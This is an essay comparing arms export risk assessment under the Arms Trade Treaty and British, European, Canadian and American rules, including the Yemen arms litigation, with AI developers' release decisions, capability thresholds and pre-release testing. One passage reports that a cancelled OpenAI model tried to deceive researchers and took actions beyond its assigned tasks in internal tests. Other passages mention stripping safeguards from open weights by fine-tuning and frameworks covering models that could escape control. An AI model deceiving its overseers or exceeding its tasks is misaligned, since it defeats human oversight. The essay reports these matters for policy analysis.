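# Arms transfer risk assessment as a model for frontier AI release decisions

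## How arms exports are licensed and how AI models are released

Arms transfer risk assessment is the examination a government makes before it permits the export of a weapon, a component or military know-how. Officials ask who will receive the export, what the recipient is likely to do with it, and whether it may end up with someone else. They then grant or refuse an export licence. Since 2014 the Arms Trade Treaty has obliged its member states to assess arms exports in this way and to refuse some of them.

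Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, often called frontier models, face what looks like a similar decision. A model that can write software or explain laboratory methods is useful to many people, but a few of them may want it for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that companies' release decisions now directly affect the danger from weapons of mass destruction, and that these companies can alter global security faster than governments can write rules. The companies usually make these decisions themselves, although in June 2026 the United States required export licences for two models already on sale.

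### One arms export, from request to decision

Suppose a British company wants to sell 200 thermal weapon sights to a foreign army. Britain is a convenient example because it publishes its procedure in some detail. It received 14,849 applications for its standard licence in 2025, according to the *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026).

The company first classifies the sights by looking for them on a consolidated list of military and "dual-use" items (goods, software or technology with both civil and military applications). Weapon sights are on the military part of the list. An unlisted item may still need a licence under "catch-all" controls if there is concern that it will be used in a programme for weapons of mass destruction or by a military user in an embargoed country. Classification determines only whether the government will examine the sale and involves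 no judgement about the buyer.

The UK government's guidance for applicants, *Standard individual export licences (SIELs)*, requires an application to state model numbers, quantity, value, destination and what each item is for. The application must also give details of the consignee who first takes delivery, the end-user who will use the goods or build them into something else, and any ultimate end-user further along the chain. The end-user signs an undertaking, the usual form of end-use assurance (a recipient's promise about who will use an item, for what, and whether it may be passed on). Where the customer is a foreign government, as here, officials may accept a purchase order or contract instead, but they will not issue a SIEL without one of these documents.

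The file then goes to the Export Control Joint Unit, which brings together staff from three ministries. Officials from the Department for Business and Trade sort the application, technical specialists check the classification, and an intelligence team makes further checks. The unit then consults the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. The Foreign Office considers whether the army might use the sights for internal repression or in a serious violation of international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in war), and how the sale would affect peace and security. It draws on its country desks, embassies, non-governmental organisations and credible press reports. The Ministry of Defence considers whether anyone might use the sights against British or allied forces. The two ministries jointly lead on the risk of diversion, which means an item reaching a user or being put to a use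 that nobody approved.

The advisers assess the application against the published Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, and the unit does not license an export that is inconsistent with them. If a department recommends refusal, the departments meet. The Secretary of State for Business and Trade is responsible for the decision, and a company can appeal against a refusal. The unit aims to decide 70% of standard applications within 20 working days and 99% within 60, but the UK government concedes that it missed these targets in 2025.

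A licence for the sights would last two years or until the company had shipped all 200, whichever came first. The company could not transfer it to another exporter, and would have to quote the licence number to customs and keep records for inspectors. The government can amend, suspend or revoke a licence, and a breach can lead to up to ten years in prison. Nearly all of these controls apply to the exporter, whom British courts can reach. After delivery, Britain can rely only on the army's promise and whatever influence it has with that army's government.

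### The Arms Trade Treaty

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) in April 2013, and it entered into force on 24 December 2014. *Arms Trade Treaty*, an outline by the ATT Secretariat, lists eight categories of weapon that every member must control, from battle tanks and warships to small arms. The main obligations also cover ammunition and parts from which a recipient could assemble the weapons. The treaty governs movement across borders but does not regulate production or possession within a country.

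Article 6 prohibits some transfers regardless of any other consideration. A member may not authorise a transfer that would break a United Nations arms embargo or the member's other international obligations. It also may not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes.

Exports that pass Article 6 are then assessed under Article 7. The exporting state must consider whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. It must also consider whether the arms could be used to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, or offences under terrorism and organised crime conventions that the exporting state has joined. It must take into account the risk of serious gender-based violence and of serious violence against women and children. It then considers measures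 that could mitigate the risks, such as a programme agreed with the importing state. If it still finds an "overriding risk", a phrase whose meaning states dispute, it must refuse the export.

Under Article 11, the exporter must also assess the risk of diversion, and importing, transit and exporting states must cooperate and exchange information to reduce it. The treaty encourages an exporter to reconsider a licence when new information appears, but does not explicitly require any control over weapons after delivery.

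The Arms Trade Treaty's wording is deliberately loose. *Taking Stock of the Arms Trade Treaty* (Beijer, 2021) traces this to the negotiations, in which exporting governments insisted on interpreting the text themselves and few governments, exporters or not, wanted an international body to rule on individual cases. Each member therefore decides how much awareness amounts to "knowledge" under Article 6 and what counts as "facilitating" a violation under Article 7. Two members can apply the same article to the same buyer and reach opposite conclusions without either clearly breaching the treaty.

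The Arms Trade Treaty had 118 members when they met in Geneva on 24 August 2026, and another 25 states had signed but not ratified it, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). One of those signatories, the United States, gave notice in July 2019 that it does not intend to join. China took part in the meeting as a member, and Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates took part as signatories. Russia, India, Israel, Ukraine and Belarus do not appear among the participants. Beijer reported that eight of the 25 largest exporters of major arms in 2016–20 were outside the treaty and made 62% of all recorded exports, while the 17 that had joined made 35%. Those shares will have changed since then, but the United States, the largest exporter, is still outside the treaty.

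### European, British, Canadian and American rules

The treaty sets a minimum, and several exporters have more exact rules. The European Union's Common Position requires member states to judge applications against eight criteria, though each government still decides its own licences. The best-known criterion requires governments to refuse a licence where there is a "clear risk" that the recipient might use the equipment in serious violations of humanitarian law, and British rules use the same threshold. The Union amended the Common Position in April 2025 through Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779 (2025). Its member states issued more than 31,000 arms export licences in 2024, worth nearly €316 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU arms export rules face scrutiny as global conflicts sustain illicit trade* (2026).

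Canada joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019 and wrote the Article 7 criteria into its Export and Import Permits Act. The Act replaces the treaty's "overriding risk" with "substantial risk." If the foreign minister finds a substantial risk after considering mitigation, the minister must refuse the permit.

The United States regulates arms exports under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026) describes the process for private sales. A company registers with the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, establishes whether its product is on the US Munitions List, and applies for a licence. State Department bureaus examine the foreign policy implications, and the Department of Defense may review the technology. For large sales, the State Department must notify Congress and wait for a review period to expire.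 The directorate can then approve the application, approve it with conditions, return it for the company to complete, or deny it. Embassy staff later visit some recipients to check on the goods, under a programme called Blue Lantern. The State Department authorised $226.8 billion of such private sales in the 2025 financial year, 13% more than the year before. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles dual-use goods.

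American policy on how to weigh these cases has changed twice since the start of 2025. In April 2025, President Trump restored his first-term policy, set out in the White House's 2018 *National Security Presidential Memorandum on United States Conventional Arms Transfer Policy*. The memorandum forbids a transfer if the government has "actual knowledge" that the recipient will use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or listed war crimes. Without such knowledge, the government weighs the risk of human rights abuse alongside many other considerations, including the effect on American industry and whether the buyer could get a comparable system from a foreign competitor. AI developers make a similar comparison with available alternatives when they discuss marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

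The second change came on 6 February 2026 with Executive Order 14383, which the Federal Register published as *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026). It directs officials to use foreign purchases to build up American production, to draw up a catalogue of weapons to encourage allies to buy, and to lighten the "onerous" process by which a buyer gets permission to pass American arms to a third party. It also orders new criteria for deciding which weapons need the closest monitoring after delivery. The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* objects that the order puts commercial aims above strategic ones. That seems a fair reading of the order's objectives, which are mostly industrial. But the order supplements the 2018 memorandum without replacing it, so the human rights considerations and the "actual knowledge"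 rule remain in force. It is harder to tell from the documents how much weight officials now give them.

### One AI release

When a company finishes training a new model, it has a file of model weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

Before release, the company's staff, and sometimes outside specialists or a government institute, test the model with tasks that would reveal dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or correcting a faulty step in making a pathogen. Many developers compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards or withholding the model. The company then trains the model to refuse certain requests, and it may add separate filters that screen what users type and what the model answers.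 Testers try to get past these safeguards.

What remains is the form of release, and there are broadly three.

- **Vetted access:** the model stays on the provider's computers, and only organisations or people whom the provider or a government has approved can use it.
- **Hosted access:** the model also stays on the provider's computers, but members of the public can use it through an app or a programming interface (API). The provider can watch for misuse, close accounts, change the filters or withdraw the model.
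- **Open-weight release:** the company publishes the weights for anyone to download.

A company can move along this range, starting with a few approved testers and widening access as it learns more. It can also narrow access again, unless it has published the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall published weights, and that anyone who has them can remove the built-in safeguards by further training at little cost. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they adapt a model, and standard tests often miss the damage. A developer can attach licence terms, but these are hard to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

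Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that the industry had no commonly adopted standard for deciding which models to release openly. One company could release, with minimal evaluation, a model that another thought too dangerous to publish. Meta had just released the weights of its most advanced models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. The paper proposes a tiered approach in which developers must demonstrate safety to release models more openly. Like arms export licensing, this approach makes permission depend on a prior assessment, but it does not specify who would give permission.

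### Four differences

An arms licence usually names a recipient, so the British officials in the example can study one army's record, hold its signed undertaking and ask how well it guards its stores. Vetted access allows something close to this. With hosted access the provider may know little more than an email address and a payment card, and with open weights there is no list of recipients to examine. Open and general arms licences also let exporters ship to a class of recipients, often without a fixed quantity, but the ATT Secretariat notes that states mostly keep them for transfers they consider low-risk. Open-weight releases are limited to low-risk models only if the developer's own policy or a law requires it.

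Weapons are also hard to copy. An army that buys 200 sights has only those 200, so the quantity on the licence is a real limit, and the army loses any sight that leaks to a militia. A downloaded model can be copied to a thousand places within a day, leaving the original intact. Export regulators have some experience with this problem, since controls cover blueprints, software and know-how as well as hardware. US manufacturing licence agreements, for instance, authorise foreign firms to make US-designed weapons. But a firm with blueprints still needs a factory, skilled workers and materials to make a weapon, whereas someone with model weights needs only computers.

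The company selling the sights wants the sale, but a minister who does not own the company decides whether to allow it. An AI developer commonly judges for itself the danger of a product from which it expects to earn money or reputation. This contrast is limited, because governments can also want arms sales to go ahead. Under the US Foreign Military Sales programme, which the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025) describes, the government itself sells the weapons to foreign states. Even where private firms sell, the 2018 memorandum commits officials to "advocate strongly" for them, and in Britain the deciding minister is the minister for trade.

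The last difference is that a general-purpose model's uses are harder to predict than a weapon's. Officials know roughly what a weapon sight does and are mainly unsure whom the army will aim it at. A model's uses vary with its users, and nobody has thought of some of them at the time of release. Nearly identical requests may help one user find a flaw in her own company's software and another find the same flaw in a hospital's. Controls on tanks and warships are a poor guide to such a product. Dual-use controls come closer, because they already cover lasers, bearings and chemical equipment that mostly go to factories with legitimate uses for them, and they combine technical specifications with questions about the end-user. However, those controls lie largely outside the Arms Trade Treaty, whose required list covers only conventional weapons, their ammunition and their parts.

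## Exports refused outright and the capability thresholds of AI companies

Before British officials weigh the sale of the 200 weapon sights, they must establish that the Arms Trade Treaty does not forbid it. If it does, they must refuse the sale regardless of the buyer's promises or the contract's value. Article 6 contains three such prohibitions, which apply to imports, transit and brokering as well as exports, whereas the risk assessment in Article 7 applies only to exports.

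### The three prohibitions in Article 6

Article 6(1) forbids a transfer that would break binding measures of the United Nations Security Council, "in particular arms embargoes". These measures also include sanctions on named people and organisations where the sanctions concern weapons under the treaty, according to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation's *Voluntary Guide to Implementing Articles 6 & 7*, in the draft that went to the 2024 conference of members. Officials can usually tell whether Article 6(1) forbids a transfer by checking a list.

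Article 6(2) forbids a transfer that would violate a member's relevant obligations under other international agreements it has joined. For example, a state that belongs to the Convention on Cluster Munitions may not supply those weapons to any army for use in war, however good that army's record. What the rule forbids therefore varies from one member to the next.

It is less clear whether human rights treaties count. Naser, Ramos and colleagues (2022) argue in *Arms transfer prohibitions due to human rights violations abroad* that they do. On the day the General Assembly adopted the treaty, Mexico read a declaration on behalf of 98 states that included human rights agreements among the relevant obligations. But the transfer itself must also violate the exporter's obligation, and human rights treaties mostly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction. An Iraqi mine clearer named Tugar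 faced this difficulty when he stepped on a mine that an Italian company had supplied to Iraq and complained that Italy had failed to protect his right to life. In 1995 the European Commission of Human Rights declared his claim inadmissible because his injury was "too remote" from Italy's failure to regulate arms transfers. Naser and colleagues want courts to read jurisdiction more broadly. Until a court does, human rights treaties probably add little to the prohibition in practice.

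Article 6(3) prohibits a state from authorising a transfer if it "has knowledge at the time of authorization" that the arms would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity, grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, attacks directed against civilians, or other war crimes defined in agreements it has joined. These categories are narrow. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, and crimes against humanity must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that follows a state's or organisation's policy. An isolated police killing in peacetime would be neither, so the exporter would consider it under Article 7 instead.

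### What a state must know, and when

States disagree about what "knowledge" means. Some hold that a government must actually know that the crime would follow. Others accept constructive knowledge, meaning what a government can normally be expected to know from information it has or could reasonably obtain. Suppose United Nations investigators have reported several times that the army buying the British sights fires on villages. A minister who never opened those reports might escape the prohibition if it requires actual knowledge, but would find that much harder if constructive knowledge is enough.

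The International Committee of the Red Cross supports the constructive standard. It told the working group that a state must refuse when it has "substantial grounds to believe" that the recipient would use the weapons for the listed crimes. Officials would have to seek out information and predict the recipient's behaviour from its record and present circumstances, but they would not need proof of past crimes beyond reasonable doubt. Governments that agreed pointed out that an exporter can rarely be certain. Other participants insisted on actual knowledge as the minimum, which is also the standard in the American memorandum of 2018.

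Most of the states that described their practice to the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation use some form of the constructive standard, but only 20 had replied, so this is weak evidence of what the whole membership thinks. The constructive standard still seems the better reading, because requiring actual knowledge would reward a government for not asking. But the constructive standard leaves officials to decide how much searching is enough, and the guide does not specify this.

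Article 6(3) also covers only what a government knows "at the time of authorization". A government that learns of a massacre a week after signing the licence has not broken the article, and the treaty merely encourages it to reconsider. Other law may require more. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that a state can breach its duty to prevent genocide if it was aware, or should normally have been aware, of a serious danger that genocide would occur. The guide concludes that a state in that position must refuse new licences and do everything in its power to halt transfers already under way. A narrow reading of Article 6(3) would not release a government from these duties under the Genocide Convention. When the evidence falls short of knowledge on either reading, the exporter assesses under Article 7 how likely the harm is.

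### Mandatory and non-mandatory criteria in Europe

The eight criteria of the European Union's Common Position include both grounds for refusal and matters for consideration. Under the first four, a government must deny the licence if the stated condition holds:

- the export would breach the member state's international obligations, such as an embargo;
- there is a clear risk that the recipient might use the equipment for internal repression or in serious violations of humanitarian law;
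- the export would provoke or prolong armed conflict, or aggravate existing tensions, in the country of destination;
- there is a clear risk that the recipient would use the equipment aggressively against another country.

The other four criteria only require the government to consider certain factors: the security of member states and their allies, the buyer's attitude to terrorism and international law, the risk of diversion, and whether the purchase would strain the buyer's economy. A government that finds a serious risk of diversion may well refuse the export, but the wording does not require it to, even though a weapon diverted to a militia can do as much harm as one that an army misuses.

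A government must refuse an export once it finds a clear risk, but this does not make the risk any easier to judge. The Common Position does not let the government weigh commercial interests against that finding. The European duty to refuse also begins well before Article 6(3) would apply, since a clear risk that a buyer might commit violations is a much lower standard than knowledge that it would.

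### Capability thresholds at three AI companies

The nearest equivalent at AI companies to refusing an export outright is the capability threshold. Companies set these rules themselves, and the rules differ in how firmly they require a company to hold a model back.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. A model crosses the lower of the two weapons thresholds if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. The other two thresholds concern models that could sabotage organisations that rely on them, and models that could automate or dramatically accelerate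 research, especially AI research.

For the weapons thresholds, Anthropic commits to maintaining protections such as filters and controlling which trusted users may bypass them. The policy does not require it to withhold the model. The policy also describes stronger measures that the whole industry should take, but Anthropic does not promise to take these alone. Every three to six months, the company must publish a report explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and a designated safety official approve the report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must approve it too.

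Anthropic's rule used to be much closer to a prohibition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk below acceptable levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026. It argued that the total danger depends on every developer, because if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

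Two duties to delay remain, and both apply only to models past the threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither situation looks likely to arise often. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The second duty also no longer applies if even one of those competitors lacks strong protections. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it may still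 pause development whenever it thinks fit, but it is not obliged to.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reached the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which the framework defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI could not deploy such a model until it had safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reached the "Critical" level if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and it then needed safeguards during development as well. OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards, and the framework required it to halt further development until it had, which was the closest any rule in these three frameworks came to a flat prohibition.

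The same version allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The September 2025 version covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that might escape human control. When a model reached one of these levels, the company had to protect its weights against theft. Before releasing the model externally, the company also had to review a safety case, a structured argument that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.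 Under the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind's adherence could depend on whether other developers adopted similar protections. This condition was looser than OpenAI's because it did not set out what the company had to establish before departing from its own rules.

Article 6 has no clause about rivals, so a state that knows an army would fire its shells at civilians cannot defend the sale by naming another country that would supply them. Article 6 may differ from the companies' rules because it has a different purpose. Article 6(3) keeps a state from helping to commit a crime, and the state helps whether or not someone else was ready to do the same. The companies are trying to reduce the total danger, so it matters to them whether a competitor's model already offers the same assistance. But each company can cite the others, and if they all do, none of their thresholds will hold. OpenAI's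 conditions and Anthropic's extra approvals make this harder but don't prevent it, because each company still judges for itself what its competitors' conduct justifies.

### Two decisions to hold a model back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026). The model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

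OpenAI did refuse to release a product that was nearly ready, but it does not seem to have been applying a capability threshold. The reported faults were in how the model behaved, while the categories tracked in the April 2025 framework covered what a model could enable or accomplish. An arms company could similarly cancel a delivery because its missiles flew off course, without knowing anything about the customer.

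Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. Amodei said that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Lotz reports that no security incident prompted the decision, which Amodei presented as a voluntary precaution. Both cases are evidence that companies sometimes hold back more than their thresholds plainly require, but weaker evidence that the thresholds would bind a company that wanted to go ahead.

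### A prohibition based on use

Article 6(3) depends on what a particular recipient would do, so a government may have to refuse to sell a rifle to one army but remain free to sell it to another. A capability threshold depends on what a model could do for a hypothetical user, such as the science graduate in Anthropic's policy, so a model can cross it even if no actual customer intends harm. Article 6(2) is more like a threshold, because it covers bans, such as the one on cluster munitions, that apply to a weapon regardless of the buyer. However, an exporter cannot lift such a ban by taking precautions, whereas a company can usually release a model that crosses a threshold once the safeguards are ready.

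A rule for models based on Article 6(3) might forbid a provider from giving someone access, or letting it continue, if the provider knows or could reasonably be expected to know that the person would use the model for a listed crime. The list could include building a biological weapon or disabling a hospital's computers. Covering continued access goes further than the treaty, which applies only at the moment of authorisation, but it makes sense for a hosted model because the provider can withdraw access at any time.

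With vetted access, the rule would work much as it does for arms, because the provider can examine the customer's record. The rule would also catch cases that capability thresholds miss. For example, a security service known for torturing dissidents might want a model to sort intercepted messages and identify the organisers of a protest. Sorting messages is an ordinary ability that crosses no threshold, and a filter designed to stop weapons research would not target it. If torture were on the list of crimes, a prohibition based on use would require the provider to refuse this customer.

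Hosted access for the public is harder because the provider has little to go on except a user's requests, although an arms exporter sees even less after delivery. A constructive standard would require the provider to look for warning signs, and therefore to monitor many innocent conversations. A careful criminal could still split the work into harmless-looking requests or spread it over several accounts. The rule would stop people who reveal their plans, but in other cases providers and regulators would repeatedly dispute what the provider should have noticed.

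The prohibition does not work for open weights. It will almost never apply if the publisher must know something about an identifiable user. If it is enough to know that somebody will eventually use the model for a listed crime, the prohibition could stop the release of almost any capable and popular model. A court might avoid both results by asking how directly the release led to the harm, as the European Commission of Human Rights did in Tugar's case, but most publishers would then probably not be held responsible. A capability threshold is more useful here because a developer can test the model before release without knowing who will download it.

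A rule about users' intentions would also not cover harm that no user intends. OpenAI's testers found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra by examining the model, and checks on its future customers would not have revealed them.

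## What evidence of likely misuse is required

Even if no prohibition applies to the 200 weapon sights, British officials have to predict what the army will do with them. They infer this from how the army has behaved, what its government promises, and whether its commanders can keep those promises. AI developers often have no particular customer to study, so they rely mainly on tests of the model.

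### What officials look for

The User's Guide, the European Union's guidance on its Common Position, influenced how British officials designed their own procedures. The UK government accepted in a 2024 court filing, its *Summary Grounds of Defence*, that the guide "still has some relevance".

*Campaign Against Arms Trade v The Secretary of State for International Trade* (Etherton, Irwin and Singh, 2019) quotes the guide's three main lines of inquiry, which are the recipient's past and present record of respect for humanitarian law, its intentions "as expressed through formal commitments", and its capacity to use the equipment lawfully and keep it from others. For the sights, officials might ask whether the army has fired on villages, what its government has promised about protecting civilians, and whether its officers control their troops. Isolated violations need not lead to a refusal, but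 a pattern of violations, or a failure to punish them, should cause serious concern.

The importance of a buyer's record depends partly on the equipment being sold. Thermal sights would help soldiers who raid villages at night, so a record of such raids would count heavily against selling them, but it would matter much less for a sale of minesweepers. Where United Nations or European bodies have established serious human rights violations in the buyer's country, British rules require officials to exercise "special caution and vigilance", taking account of the nature of the equipment.

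Officials may use embassy reports, intelligence, the work of non-governmental organisations, and documents from the United Nations and the Red Cross. The British rules call for "reliable evidence" but do not rank these sources, and officials may disagree with any of them.

### Clear risk and substantial risk

The British and European test is whether there is a "clear risk" that the recipient "might" use the items to commit serious violations of humanitarian law. The word "might" makes the test easier to meet, and the British government has accepted in court that a single incident can be a serious violation. "Clear" makes it harder to meet, though by how much is disputed. Campaigners argued that any risk beyond the purely theoretical was clear. Popplewell and Henshaw (2023), in *Campaign Against Arms Trade v SSIT*, rejected that reading. They held that a clear risk is a concrete one "for which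 there is evidential support", but admitted that finding one involves a "nuanced value judgment".

Before Canada adopted its "substantial risk" test, the minister had to consider certain factors but could then authorise exports almost anywhere, according to a witness whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca. An Act passed in 2018 made refusal mandatory above the new threshold, as Canada Gazette's *Brokering Control List* (2019) explains. The Act does not define "substantial risk", but Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, takes it to require "a direct and foreseeable risk".

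On paper, the Canadian test looks harder to meet than the British one. In a memo on Saudi Arabia, Global Affairs Canada considered whether there was a substantial risk that the buyer "would" use the items for a listed harm, whereas British officials consider whether it "might". A "direct" risk also suggests a close link between the export and the harm. Yet the Canadian memo found no substantial risk from armoured vehicles and other military items, and Britain likewise found no clear risk from its own exports to Saudi Arabia. The choice of adjective probably matters less than what officials accept as evidence and what they do when evidence is missing, two questions that British courts spent years considering.

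### The dispute over arms for the war in Yemen

In March 2015 Saudi Arabia led a coalition of nine states into Yemen's civil war against the Houthis, a rebel movement that had taken the capital. The coalition fought mainly from the air, and Britain continued to license arms that the Saudi air force might use there. The British group Campaign Against Arms Trade (CAAT) challenged the licences in December 2015. It lost in the High Court in 2017 and appealed.

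Britain's Ministry of Defence recorded allegations against the coalition in a database called the Tracker, which contained 251 incidents by January 2017. Staff noted the source of each allegation, whether the coalition had probably carried out the strike, and whether they could identify a military target. The first version also had a box for breaches of international humanitarian law, headed "IHL breach?". Nobody entered an assessment in it, and officials removed it in about July 2016 without recording why.

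Ministers' statements became vaguer over the same period. On 12 February 2016 a Foreign Office minister told Parliament, "We have assessed that there has not been a breach of IHL". Twelve days later this became "We have not assessed that there has been a breach". The second version was more accurate, since officials were not deciding whether individual strikes had broken the law. The Foreign Office still advised that there was a risk, but not a "clear" one. Export control officials worried that Britain knew little about strikes in which the pilot chose when to fire, but they accepted the advice and called the arguments "finely balanced".

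CAAT relied on reports by a United Nations panel of experts and by groups such as Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. The groups' investigators had visited Yemen, interviewed survivors, and examined weapon fragments and satellite images. CAAT emphasized two strikes in 2016, one in August on Abs hospital, which killed 19 people, and one in October on a funeral, in which the United Nations counted 132 dead and 695 injured. CAAT accepted that the government could disagree with the reports, but argued that officials first had to decide whether the reports showed a pattern of violations.

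The British government relied on information that outsiders did not have. British liaison officers worked in the Saudi air headquarters and received reports from coalition flights, and the ministry had classified imagery and intelligence assessments. The government also treated Saudi leaders' assurances and their willingness to accept British training as evidence. It argued that it had to predict future conduct, and that a country outside the war could not reliably judge each past strike. A strike that kills civilians may be lawful if the attacker aimed at a military target, took feasible precautions and did not expect excessive civilian harm, so an investigator needs to know what the attacker knew at the time.

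In June 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled for CAAT on this point. The judges thought both kinds of evidence mattered, since outside investigators could often establish what had happened and the government's information could help explain why. They found the official process rigorous in other respects, but held that it was irrational not to try to decide whether past strikes had broken the law, and that "at least the attempt had to be made."

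Etherton and colleagues' most important reason was that, if Saudi forces had continued to violate the law despite the assurances and the training, neither was good evidence that they would obey it in future. Officials could not know whether they had done so without assessing the past strikes. Etherton and colleagues sent the decision back to the government without ordering it to stop the sales, and left open what it should conclude if it found violations.

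### The second decision and the second judgment

Officials then attempted the assessment. By October 2019 the Tracker contained 486 allegations, of which the ministry considered 331 credible. A panel of a military lawyer, an airman and someone who understood operations in Yemen examined the incidents. Where it had enough information, the panel judged a violation "possible" or "unlikely", and officials treated every "possible" violation as if it were established.

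Officials did not have enough information to assess about half of the credible allegations against Saudi Arabia. They judged a violation possible in a small number of the rest and unlikely in more than four times that number. The exact numbers are secret. Officials noted with concern that half of the possible violations were recent, but they saw no common weakness behind them. On 7 July 2020 the minister announced that the possible violations were "isolated incidents", which had occurred at different times, in different circumstances and for different reasons. She found no clear risk and decided to continue granting licences.

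CAAT sued again. It argued that officials had missed violations, that they had wrongly found no pattern, and that a clear risk existed even on their own findings. It also argued that the minister had misunderstood what made a violation "serious". In June 2023 the High Court rejected all four arguments, partly on evidence that CAAT's own lawyers could not see. Security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, examined that evidence on CAAT's behalf.

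The judges held that the main issue was whether Saudi Arabia was willing and able to obey the law, and that past violations mattered only if they revealed an uncorrected weakness. They gave weight to Saudi cooperation after the worst strikes and to a fall in allegations. A list compiled by Mwatana, a Yemeni human rights group on CAAT's side, contained 75 incidents for 2015 and nine for 2019. The judges also noted that officials had rejected about a fifth of the most prominent allegations as not credible, and that the United Nations panel had raised about three-quarters of the rejected ones. They thought this justified caution about outside reports.

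The weakest part of the official method was its treatment of incidents that officials could not explain. Mwatana argued that officials should count an incident as a possible violation, or ask Saudi Arabia for more information, if there was a plausible case of a violation and nothing to contradict it. Popplewell and Henshaw replied that an unexplained incident could not help predict a future one, and that asking about all of them would damage relations for little benefit. But the main source of explanations was the coalition's investigative body, the Joint Incidents Assessment Team. Officials tended to record "insufficient information" where it had not published a report, so the buyer's side had considerable influence over which incidents could count against it.

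Officials searched the unexplained cases for patterns. It is unclear how well this could work, because they were looking for common causes among strikes whose causes they did not know. Separately, a senior official was worried about the military analysts' reasoning on the possible violations, and summarised it in an email as "it's not a pattern because it's what we would expect". The analysts replied that most unlawful airstrikes involve disproportionate harm or inadequate precautions, so two strikes could both fit one of these broad descriptions without sharing a cause. The judges found that explanation rational.

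The 2023 judgment established only that a reasonable minister could find no clear risk, not that the finding was correct. It also settled that gaps in the evidence favour the sale, because the minister must refuse only when the evidence shows a clear risk.

### How developers gather evidence

AI developers can examine their product more thoroughly than an exporter can examine a foreign army. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes three main methods. In automated assessments, the model attempts a fixed set of tasks, such as exploiting known software flaws. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe it for dangerous abilities and ways around its safeguards. In human uplift trials, researchers measure how much the model helps people. They might give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how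 well the two groups plan a laboratory procedure.

An uplift trial comes closest to measuring marginal risk, because it compares people who have the model with people who do not. The result depends heavily on what the second group uses instead. A model may help a great deal compared with a search engine but hardly at all compared with a model that anyone can already download, and Zhang notes that researchers often find it difficult to establish a shared baseline. The result also depends on who takes part, and a trial of biology students working for an afternoon is a poor guide to what a group with its own laboratory could do in a year.

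Automated tests are quicker, but their results are harder to turn into a judgement about harm. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the leading models scored within five points of estimated human expert performance. OpenAI concluded that the release could add to biological risk. But other open-weight models performed comparably, so the score alone did not establish how much risk the release could add.

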